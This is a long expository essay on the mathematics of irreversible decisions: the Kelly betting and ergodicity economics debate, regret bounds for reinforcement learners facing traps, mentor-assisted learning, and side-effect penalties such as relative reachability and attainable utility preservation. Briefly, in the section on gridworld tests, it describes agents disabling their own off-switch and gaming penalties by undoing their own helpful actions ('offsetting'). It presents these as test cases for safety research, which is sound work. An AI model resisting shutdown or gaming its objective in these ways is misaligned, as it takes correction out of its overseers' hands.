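Later critics have mostly asked whether Peters adds anything to Kelly. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters (2023), answer that Ford and Kay mistakenly confine the theory to cases with no measurable uncertainty. They also cite the laboratory results as a case where the two theories make different predictions.

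Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, tried to reverse the objection. They describe a gamble in which expected utility grows by 5% per round while any individual gambler's utility shrinks by about 5% per round in the long run. This shows that the average across gamblers differs from the average over time. Samuelson never denied that, and the example doesn't settle how to weigh unlikely fortunes against likely losses.

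*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares growth optimisation with expected utility theory on the problem of dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one. The growth rule gives the same answer as expected utility with a relative risk aversion of 1. Under expected utility, an investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 should hold half as much of the risky asset. Toda then describes a person who lives for three periods, earns an income outside the market and decides how much to consume. Standard theory can solve this problem, and Toda doubts that growth optimisation can help with it.

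The gap is real, and it matters here because income and consumption determine whether a loss is recoverable. But "pseudoscience" goes too far. Toda bases this label largely on a lack of testable predictions, yet he names one himself, the share of wealth that investors should hold in the risky asset. Peters calls growth optimisation a null model, a simple starting point with the shortcomings that such models have.

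### What happens when an assumption goes

The two sides agree about more of the set-up than the tone of the dispute suggests.

| | Kelly and Breiman | Peters | Samuelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible stakes | Yes | Yes, where gambles are proportional to wealth | Not in dispute |
| Repeated play | Endless, with winnings reinvested | Long enough for the growth rate to settle | Any fixed number of rounds |
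| Outside income | None | None in the coin example | None in this argument, though utility theory can include it |
| Zero wealth | Permanent | Permanent, but proportional losses never reach it | Permanent, and as bad as the agent's utility function makes it |

Suppose first that money comes in whole units. Ziemba assumes that a Kelly bettor would round her stakes down and so would never bet her last unit. With the 0.6 coin, she stakes a fifth of her money, so she would stop once she was down to four units, because a fifth of four is less than one. She would still have money but could never bet again. If she starts with only one unit, she must either bet it or never play.

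A deadline can make it better to risk ruin. If the gambler needs twice the money she has tonight to pay for an operation, and there is time for only one toss, Kelly's rule gives her no chance of getting it, while staking everything gives her a 60% chance. Kelly acknowledged that the choice in a game of fixed length depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Breiman worked out the stakes that maximise the chance of reaching a target within a set number of plays, and they differ from Kelly's.

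Outside income similarly lets a gambler risk more of the cash she has. Suppose she has 100 in hand and is certain to receive another 400 before the next toss. With log utility she should stake a fifth of the combined 500, which is all her cash, and she can recover if she loses it. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* applies the same reasoning to young workers, whose future earnings are a hedge that lets them hold more shares than people near retirement. Kelly gives the extreme case of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every week, since he will get another dollar the next week whether he wins or loses.

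The possibility of rescue changes the ruin formula. Suppose that whenever the gambler who bets one unit at a time reaches zero, a friend gives her one unit with probability s, and otherwise she is permanently ruined. Starting from one unit, her chance R of permanent ruin satisfies R = (2/3)[(1 − s) + sR]. With s = 0.9, R is one in six, compared with two in three without a friend. If she starts with five units, the chance falls from 13% to about 3%. If the friend always pays, she can be reckless, because permanent ruin is impossible and the friend bears the loss. When she starts with one unit and keeps betting one at a time, the friend pays two units on average.

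Regular bills, by contrast, favor larger bets. If the gambler has ten units and must pay one unit per round to live, refusing to bet ruins her in ten rounds. Kelly's stake of two units earns only 0.4 units per round on average, and she would need to stake five units, half her money, to break even on average at first. Below 25 units, Kelly's stake earns less on average than her living costs, so betting cautiously is no longer a way to survive.

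All these calculations also assume the odds are known. If the coin comes up heads 55% of the time but the gambler believes it is 60%, her stake of 20% is twice the correct Kelly fraction, and her long-run growth is very slightly below zero. She could find out the true odds by watching flips or making small bets, as long as her early mistakes leave her with money to bet.

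## The view that a learner must assume recovery is possible or have help

The gambler who misjudged her coin could learn its true odds from small bets, because she could afford to lose them. But an agent may sometimes have to go through a door to find out what is on the other side, and the door may lock behind it. Learning theorists try to prove limits on how much an agent loses while it learns how its world works. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of these proofs assume, openly or not, that the agent can recover from any mistake. Most of the exceptions give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, and a few let it ask for help instead.

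### Two doors

The "Heaven or Hell" problem can be written out as two possible worlds, each with a left door and a right door. In one world, the left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the right door leads to a room that gives no reward. In the other world, the rooms are swapped. The doors look alike, neither room has an exit, and the agent must choose at the first step.

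Suppose the agent goes left with probability q. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with a policy that knew the right door. Over T steps the expected regret is (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and no learner can guarantee less than T/2 in both worlds. An agent that tosses a fair coin loses exactly T/2 on average in each.

Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step goes to zero as the run gets longer. Here the average loss stays at half a unit. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence when it chooses and no use for evidence afterwards. Waiting helped the owner of the wild site because news arrived in the second period, but an agent waiting in front of these doors would learn nothing. Kosoy (2019) gives nearly the same argument in *Delegative Reinforcement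 Learning* and concludes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

A decision theorist might reply that real agents are rarely so ignorant. An agent that is 90% confident that the left door is the good one should go left, with an expected loss of T/10. But even this minimum loss grows in proportion to T, and the agent needs some basis for its 90% confidence. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior probability for each possible world and updates it on evidence, may explore too little to overcome a bad prior. Fear of traps can have this effect, because an agent that is sure every untried door leads to an empty room will never try one and so will never find out that it was wrong.

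### Resets and ways back

The most common response is to study only worlds in which the agent gets another chance. Suppose something returns the agent to the two doors every 100 steps. If it picks a door at random in the first round, it loses 50 on average in that round and then knows which door to choose. Its average loss over 10,000 steps is therefore 50 instead of 5,000.

Most models with resets assume that they happen automatically and take no effort, but a robot that has fallen over may need someone to pick it up. Dai therefore treats a reset as an action the learner chooses, and measures how safely an algorithm learns by counting the resets it uses.

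The other common assumption is that the MDP is communicating, so the agent can always get back without help. The loss from a mistake then depends on how long it takes to get back. Theorists measure this with the diameter D. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the shortest average time, and D is the longest of these times.

Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer designed an algorithm for this setting that keeps track of the MDPs that fit its data and acts as if the most favourable one were true. This optimism means the agent tends to explore whatever it hasn't tried, which is an efficient way to learn if it can always come back but is otherwise dangerous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the regret bound as Õ(DS√(AT)), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Because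 the bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step goes to zero.

The workshop with restarts shows how much depends on D. The longest journey, from "off" to one of the rooms, takes 1/p + 1 steps on average when the operator restarts the agent with probability p per step. The workshop has four states and at most four actions. The figures below leave out constants and logarithms.

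| Restart probability p | Diameter D | Regret bound over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 88,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 8 million |
| 0 | infinite | none |

An agent that can earn at most 1 per step cannot lose more than a million in a million steps, so the bound in the second row is useless at that point. It becomes informative only after about 64 million steps. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily as restarts become rarer, rather than failing suddenly when "off" becomes permanent, and for an agent that runs for a limited time it may be useless long before p reaches zero. A better algorithm could not remove the problem, because the lower bound on regret that Leike and colleagues cite, of order √(DSAT), also grows with the diameter.

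The diameter counts steps rather than lost reward, so a detour that loses little reward can still make it large. Dai replaces it with a "maximum expected hitting cost", which measures the reward lost in getting from one state to another. If the driver on the ring road earned nearly full pay during her 100-step trip back to the depot, the trip would count as 100 steps in the diameter but only a small loss in Dai's measure.

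### Recovering fast enough

Ryabko and Hutter drop the requirement that the agent can return to every state. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy still achieves the best possible long-run average reward. Recoverability is not quite enough for learning, because an agent may need as long to repair a mistake as it took to make it.

One of their examples works like a staircase on which only the bottom step gives a reward. An agent that climbs n steps by mistake can always recover, but it needs n more steps to get back down. If a chute took the agent straight to the bottom, recovery would take one step from any height.

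Ryabko and Hutter therefore define a stricter condition, value-stability. Suppose one agent takes k bad actions before learning the truth, while another acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first agent's further losses relative to the second are o(k), meaning that their ratio to k goes to zero as k grows. Of the two staircases, only the one with a chute is value-stable. An MDP with finitely many states is value-stable if some policy keeps visiting every state.

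For any countable class (one whose members can be put in a numbered list) of value-stable environments, a single policy can provably achieve the best long-run average in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, a policy can come arbitrarily close to the best average again and again, but its average may drop in between.

A second example shows why slow recovery is a problem. An agent can press button A or button B. In the basic world, A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0. In each alternative world, B starts to give 2 once the agent has pressed A some minimum number of times and has then pressed B more times in a row than it has ever pressed A. An agent that has pressed A 1,000 times must therefore press B more than 1,000 times in a row to rule out the alternatives whose minimum is 1,000 or less. If it is in the basic world, its average reward has by then fallen below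 one half. It can go back to A, but alternatives with higher minimums remain, so it has to repeat the test with longer and longer runs of B. No policy does as well as possible in all these worlds, even though none of them contains a trap.

Fast recovery isn't enough either if the class of worlds is too large. Suppose the agent has to predict the next item in a sequence and its predictions don't affect what comes next. It then recovers from every mistake immediately. Yet for any prediction policy there is some sequence on which it is wrong every time, so no policy can learn all possible sequences.

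### The recoverability condition

Leike and colleagues give a condition for agents that discount future rewards. Their agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. They prove that the agent is "asymptotically optimal in mean", which means that the expected difference between the best value available from its current situation and the value of its own policy goes to zero, whatever situation its past actions have led to.

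Let V\*(hₜ) be the best discounted value available after the history hₜ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let π\* be the optimal policy. An environment satisfies the recoverability condition if

sup_π | E^π\*[V\*(hₜ)] − E^π[V\*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

The first term is what an agent can expect if it has acted optimally up to time t. The second is what it can expect if it has followed some other policy π until then and acts optimally afterward. "Sup" means the condition covers even the worst choice of π. The difference must go to zero. In the two-door example, the difference is 1 at every t after the choice.

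Asymptotic optimality concerns only the gap between what the agent earns and what it could earn from its current position. The recoverability condition closes a second gap, between what the agent could earn from that position and what it could have earned if it had never made a mistake. Leike and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in any environment that meets the condition, provided the discounting satisfies some technical assumptions. The theorem doesn't show how quickly the agent's average regret shrinks.

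The converse is false. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another gives nothing, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses just 20 units of reward in its first million steps, but it never stops pulling the bad lever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

Fixed geometric discounting makes the recoverability condition very hard to satisfy, because the agent looks the same distance ahead however long it has been running. With γ = 0.99, the driver loses 63% of the available value by taking the 100-step detour, whether at step ten or step ten billion. The difference between the two terms never shrinks, so the condition fails. It fails even in the workshop with "off" bricked up and reward only in room A, because an agent in room B always loses two steps, or about 2% of the available value. The condition would hold only if the ways back kept getting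 shorter over time.

This failure can give the driver linear regret even when she can go back at any time. Suppose a lay-by 100 steps from the depot gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while the depot gives 1. If she ends up in the lay-by while exploring, staying is worth 50 to her and going back is worth about 37. She therefore stays forever, which is optimal by her own standard, and gets 0.5 less per step than a driver who never left the depot.

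An agent that becomes more patient avoids this. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent's horizon, the distance it looks ahead, grow roughly as √t. An agent taking the 100-step detour then loses about 39% of the available value at step 10,000, 5% at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million. With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states meets the condition. The horizon must grow more slowly than t, because otherwise the agent might keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration.

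### How a trapped agent can count as successful

Strangely, without the recoverability condition, an agent that has gone through the wrong door still counts as asymptotically optimal. All its actions are worth zero, so it cannot improve its situation and whatever it does is optimal.

Plaut and colleagues find the same problem in definitions of regret that compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent has reached. Suppose regret at each step is the difference in discounted value, with γ = 0.99. Choosing the wrong door then adds 100 to the regret at the first step and nothing at any later one. Over a million steps the average regret is 0.0001, so the agent looks like a successful learner although it has received no reward. If regret instead compares the agent with a policy that starts in the same state and follows its own trajectory, the total regret is a million.

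Kosoy similarly objects to some forms of episodic learning, which calculate the regret for each episode by taking the results of all earlier episodes as given. Algorithms designed to do well on this measure in a wide enough range of worlds explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Leike and colleagues write that an asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore all the traps, because any of them "might contain hidden treasure".

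These measures have some merit because they separate whether an agent has learned how its world works from whether it was lucky at the start. If the agent is training in a simulation, what it has learned may be all that matters. The measures are of little use for Kosoy's examples of spacecraft and surgery, where a simulation may leave out the details that cause the disaster.

Ryabko and Hutter propose a more modest target for worlds that contain traps, namely the best average reward an agent can still be sure of, whatever finite sequence of actions it has already taken. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a learner can always achieve at least this much. The guarantee is useful if the worst room in a building gives a reward of 0.8 per step, but in the two-door example it only guarantees an average of zero.

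### Exploring only where there is a way back

The other approach allows traps but gives the agent some information about them. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most physical systems would break before a standard algorithm had explored them properly. They define safety as keeping the ability to return, and let the agent explore only in ways that preserve it. Restricting the agent to the full set of guaranteed safe policies is NP-hard, so no known method can do this efficiently on every large problem. Their algorithm therefore searches only some of the safe policies, which keeps the agent safe but may make it explore less than it could. In experiments that included Martian terrain, the algorithm still explored better than classical methods.

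*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes simulations of a rover in a 120 by 70 metre area near a Martian crater. A rover that avoided dangerous ground but didn't check for a way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Checking only reachability was no better, because every location in the model was reachable, including those in the crater. A rover that used both tests explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

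Both methods depend on the agent knowing about a way back before it sets off. The rover could use a statistical model to judge ground it had not yet crossed. An agent in front of the two doors has no such model, so if it is allowed to stay outside, it will stay there forever and earn no reward.

Returnability is also a stricter requirement than avoiding lost value. It would forbid stirring cream into coffee, which can't be undone but loses nothing of value. In the workshop with a battery and no charger, every walk is irreversible because it uses charge, so an agent required to be able to return would never leave the hall. It could do work only if the designer decided that the charge doesn't count as part of the state to which it must return.

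### Handing over the decision

Kosoy argues that no learner can deal with traps without prior knowledge, but that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy's learner picks it up by watching an advisor. At each step, the learner either acts or delegates the decision to the advisor, whose action takes effect as if the learner had chosen it.

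The advisor need only never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value and, in every state, have at least some small probability ε of taking the optimal action. Where there are no traps, even an advisor that acts at random can meet these conditions. An agent that always delegated could therefore do badly, so it has to learn to do better than its advisor.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if, under at least one remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take that action. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

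In the two-door example, the agent starts with two hypotheses. In the first, the left door is good and the advisor goes left, and in the second, both are reversed. Each door is forbidden under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor goes left, the agent rules out the second hypothesis and never needs to delegate again.

Kosoy proves that for an agent with discount factor γ, regret grows as (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4) and the number of delegations as (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4). With γ = 0.9999, the agent effectively looks 10,000 steps ahead. Ignoring constants, it loses about 1,000 units out of 10,000 and delegates about ten times. But the constants are large, and one grows as the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, the agent must look more than a million steps ahead before the regret bound is informative.

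*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a "pessimistic" agent that considers a set of possible world-models and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The agent can also defer to a mentor. It can't choose between the two doors by pessimism alone, since both have the same worst case, so the mentor has to choose. According to Plaut and colleagues, most earlier work with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, deals only with safety or guarantees reward only relative to the states the agent has already reached.

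### An agent that recognises unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's theorem applies only to worlds with a finite number of states, where the agent could in principle ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues argue that a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice, so it must decide whether a new situation is similar enough to an old one for the same advice to apply.

They call their assumption about this "local generalisation". Each state s is described by n numbers, so that any two states have a distance between them. Let π(s) be the action the mentor would take in s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in s. The assumption is that for some constant L,

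|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The left-hand side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in the current state and doing what the mentor would do in some other state s′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor would treat the smaller one changes the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the states are described in a way that puts the two spots far apart.

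The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts from ordinary prediction, where a learner guesses what the mentor would do in each state and then finds out whether it was right. The first reduction produces a learner that asks the mentor only at randomly chosen steps. If the original learner makes at most 20 mistakes and the new one asks on one step in 100, the new one makes at most 2,000 mistakes on average. These mistakes do no lasting harm, because they don't affect which states the learner is judged on.

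The second reduction deals with catastrophe. The agent uses the predictor from the previous step to propose an action. It then searches for an earlier state within distance ε of the current one where it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar, and where the mentor took the proposed action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. By local generalisation, a wrong proposal that passes this check can add at most Lε to the risk.

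The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. An agent could avoid catastrophe in a particular world by sitting still and earning nothing. But the guarantee from the second reduction holds at once for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that track the probability of moving to particular sets of states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor under all of these must visit much the same states, and so earns nearly as much reward.

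If a single number describes the state and the agent will run for 100 million steps, the figures below hold up to constants and logarithms. The agent asks about a million questions, and its predictor makes about 100 mistakes. The distance ε is 0.0001, so the mistakes add at most L/100 to the total risk of catastrophe. The regret is at most that risk times the number of steps, or 1% of the available reward if L is 1. On a longer run the agent sets a smaller ε from the start, so its total added risk is lower even though it has more chances to go wrong.

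In general, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. This is sublinear, but close to linear when n is large. By the same rough calculation, the agent needs 10⁸ steps to bring its questions down to 1% of steps when n = 1, 10¹² when n = 2, and 10⁴⁴ when n = 10. It needs so many because it has to ask about points throughout the space, and the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially with n.

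Irreversibility doesn't seem to cause this slow rate. Ortner and Ryabko studied infinite state spaces in 2012 under the assumption that every error is recoverable, and Plaut and colleagues note that the resulting regret bound has exactly the same exponent as their own. In this comparison, replacing recoverability with a mentor doesn't change how the regret bound grows with time, but the mentor has to spend time answering questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

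### When the mentor is wrong

The two regret guarantees require quite different things.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nearly as well as | the optimal policy | the mentor |
| The mentor must | never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | follow a fixed policy that carries over to similar states |
| States | finite | can be infinite |
| The agent starts with | a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor | a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way to measure similarity |

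Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of its environment. It does start without a list of possible worlds, but its ability to measure how similar situations are is a great advantage. They acknowledge that this ability amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one won't ask for help, however good the mentor is.

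Kosoy's assumptions rule out an advisor who makes an irreversible mistake. If the advisor does make one, the agent may repeat it. Suppose an icy bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each time someone crosses it, and a road is an equally good route. A sound advisor would never use the bridge. If the advisor crosses it once and survives, the agent drops every hypothesis in which the advisor never crosses, and may conclude that crossing is safe. If the agent then crosses 100 times, it has a 63% chance of falling.

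The theorem of Plaut and colleagues holds however bad the mentor is, because it measures regret against the mentor's own performance. If the mentor goes through the wrong door and the agent follows, both earn nothing forever and the agent has no regret. This is better than measuring regret from the agent's current state, since an agent that goes wrong on its own still incurs regret. But it offers no protection against a mistake the mentor would also make.

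Any guarantee of such protection needs some further assumption. Suppose the mentor recommends the left door in both worlds but is right in only one. The agent then sees the same thing in both, so the original argument still applies. If the mentor is right nine times out of ten, following the advice loses T/10 on average, which is still linear in T. A majority vote of three independent mentors of the same quality reduces this loss to 2.8% of T. Asking one mentor three times doesn't help if the mentor is sincerely mistaken.

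The mentor must also remain available. In both theorems, the bound on requests for help grows without limit as the agent's horizon gets longer, so neither covers an agent limited to a fixed number of questions, such as 1,000. Plaut and colleagues are interested in agents that could manage without a mentor by learning from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as someone may become more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. This requires minor harms to resemble major ones closely enough to serve as warnings, and an agent facing the two doors would get no such warning.

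## The view that agents should be penalised for closing off options

The learners at the two doors risked disaster because they didn't know how their world worked. An agent that knows its world perfectly can still do irreversible damage if its reward doesn't account for the damage. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how fast it carries a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will walk into the vase even if it knows the vase will break.

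A designer could penalise a robot for breaking vases, but the robot might still scratch the floor or knock over a lamp, and no designer can list everything it should leave intact. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a general penalty for making states of the world harder to reach.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a reason to expect such a penalty to work. They imagine designers correcting a mistake in the reward of an agent that works in a factory. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the factory's equipment. Broken equipment would also get in the way of many other goals, so an agent that can still achieve a wide range of goals can probably achieve the one its designers turn out to want.

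The owner of the wild site needed no penalty for closing off options, because her calculation already included what the site might be worth. The robot's reward does not account for the loss of the vase, so the penalty substitutes for that loss. The penalty would double-count the loss only if the designer also included the vase in the reward.

A flat ban on irreversible actions would be too strict, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead give the agent a total reward of

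r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far s falls short of s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

### The price of a broken vase

Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both whole.

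The simplest measure of damage is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. The "unreachability" penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. It equals 1 whether one vase is broken or both are, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

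Relative reachability looks at every state, not just the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where x ranges over all |S| states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. With one broken it can reach two, so the penalty is 0.5, and with both broken it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent then receives

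R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose each auxiliary function gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient, so that all that matters is the best state it can reach and stay in. The best of four random numbers averages 4/5, the best of two averages 2/3, and a single one averages 1/2. Breaking the first vase therefore lowers the attainable reward per step by about 0.13, and breaking the second lowers it by another 0.17, before the division that puts the penalty on a common scale.

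In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) replace the penalty with a bonus. They assume the agent may receive another task in the same room after the current one. In state s, the bonus is β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], where F(i) is the probability of task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete that task, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If each task is to reach one of the four states, a patient agent loses half the bonus by breaking one vase and three-quarters by breaking both.

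| Measure | One vase broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility, unscaled | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Share of future-task bonus lost | 0.50 | 0.75 |

All but the first measure penalise greater damage more, but none of them penalises every broken vase equally. With ten vases there are 1,024 states, and each break halves the number the agent can still reach. The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for the first vase and about 0.001 for the tenth, so an agent whose task requires it to break a few has little reason to spare the rest. The measure that uses random goals has the opposite problem, because the value the agent can attain falls by only about 0.001 when the first vase breaks and by 0.17 when the last one does. The first drop is small because the best of 512 states is nearly as good as the best of 1,024.

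Comparing only the number of reachable states can miss the loss of particular states. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent may be able to reach as many states as before, even though the vase is about to break. Relative reachability would include the loss, because it measures the reachability of each state separately.

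### Choosing a baseline

So far, only the agent can change the room. If people and natural processes can change it too, the designer has to decide which changes to penalise the agent for, and the result depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

Measuring the penalty against the starting state, the obvious baseline, can give the agent a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Suppose a dish of sushi is moving along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The future-task bonus creates the same incentive if it has no baseline. In a world that changes permanently from one state to another unless the agent stops it, an agent with γ = 0.99 will let the change happen only if the later state is at least 100 times as likely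 as the earlier one to be the goal of its next task.

An alternative is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to intervene. Suppose instead that the belt carries a vase, which will break when it reaches the end, and that the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase soon breaks in the comparison world, so an agent that rescued it keeps being penalised for the difference. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which is called offsetting.

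Stepwise inaction compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. An agent that moves a vase is penalised once and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not save it. Turner and colleagues therefore simulate several further steps of inaction after both the action and doing nothing, and compare the results.

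A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing from that point on may not give an agent a reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to leave the house to reach a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing more, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent's situation is compared with one where the door is closed and the vase is intact, which gives it a reason to close the door.

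Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effects. We want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back. That difference depends on what people want, and neither baseline contains that information. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in 2018 and inaction from the start in 2020. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) returned to the stepwise baseline.

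The 2020 version of the future-task bonus prevents interference in deterministic worlds. An imaginary reference agent follows the baseline for as long as the real agent has been working, and then both pursue the next task. The real agent receives the bonus only when both have finished, so its bonus is γ^max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the numbers of steps the real and reference agents need. This cannot exceed the γ^n′ it would receive by following the baseline, so it gains nothing by saving an option that would have disappeared anyway. If chance affects how long a task takes, two agents in the same state may finish at different times, and the proof no longer holds.

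Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing also requires that doing nothing be a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. An agent whose driving is compared with a crash will not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Tests on small boards

The early experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares several measures and baselines. In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it can't be recovered, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Either push makes the exact starting position unreachable, so the unreachability penalty is the same for both. Agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner under every baseline,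 while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the longer path.

These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β for each penalty in each environment that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. The agent had no access to this measure, but a designer who had it would have little need for a general penalty. In 2020 they used a fairer rule, choosing the largest β that still let the agent do its task. This rule requires no knowledge of the side effects.

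Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five boards, varying one of its design choices at a time. Each board had one action the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
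| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The baseline explains the failures with the vase and the pallet. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their baseline and also counts gains. The choice between states and goals thus mattered less on these boards than the choice of baseline. AUP has a practical advantage in computation, since relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. The random goals also worked better than one might expect, and five were enough on the crate board.

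In the future-task experiments, a reward for keeping the starting state reachable prevented damage only where the task required no irreversible action. On a board with three boxes to avoid and three coins to collect, agents with that reward caused three side effects per episode, as many as agents with no extra reward. The exact future-task method caused none on the two-box board but ran out of memory on the three-box board, where a neural network approximation caused about one per episode.

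### Larger worlds and language models

SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, is a much harder test, with billions of possible states. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, but nothing for green patterns elsewhere, which it can easily destroy. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

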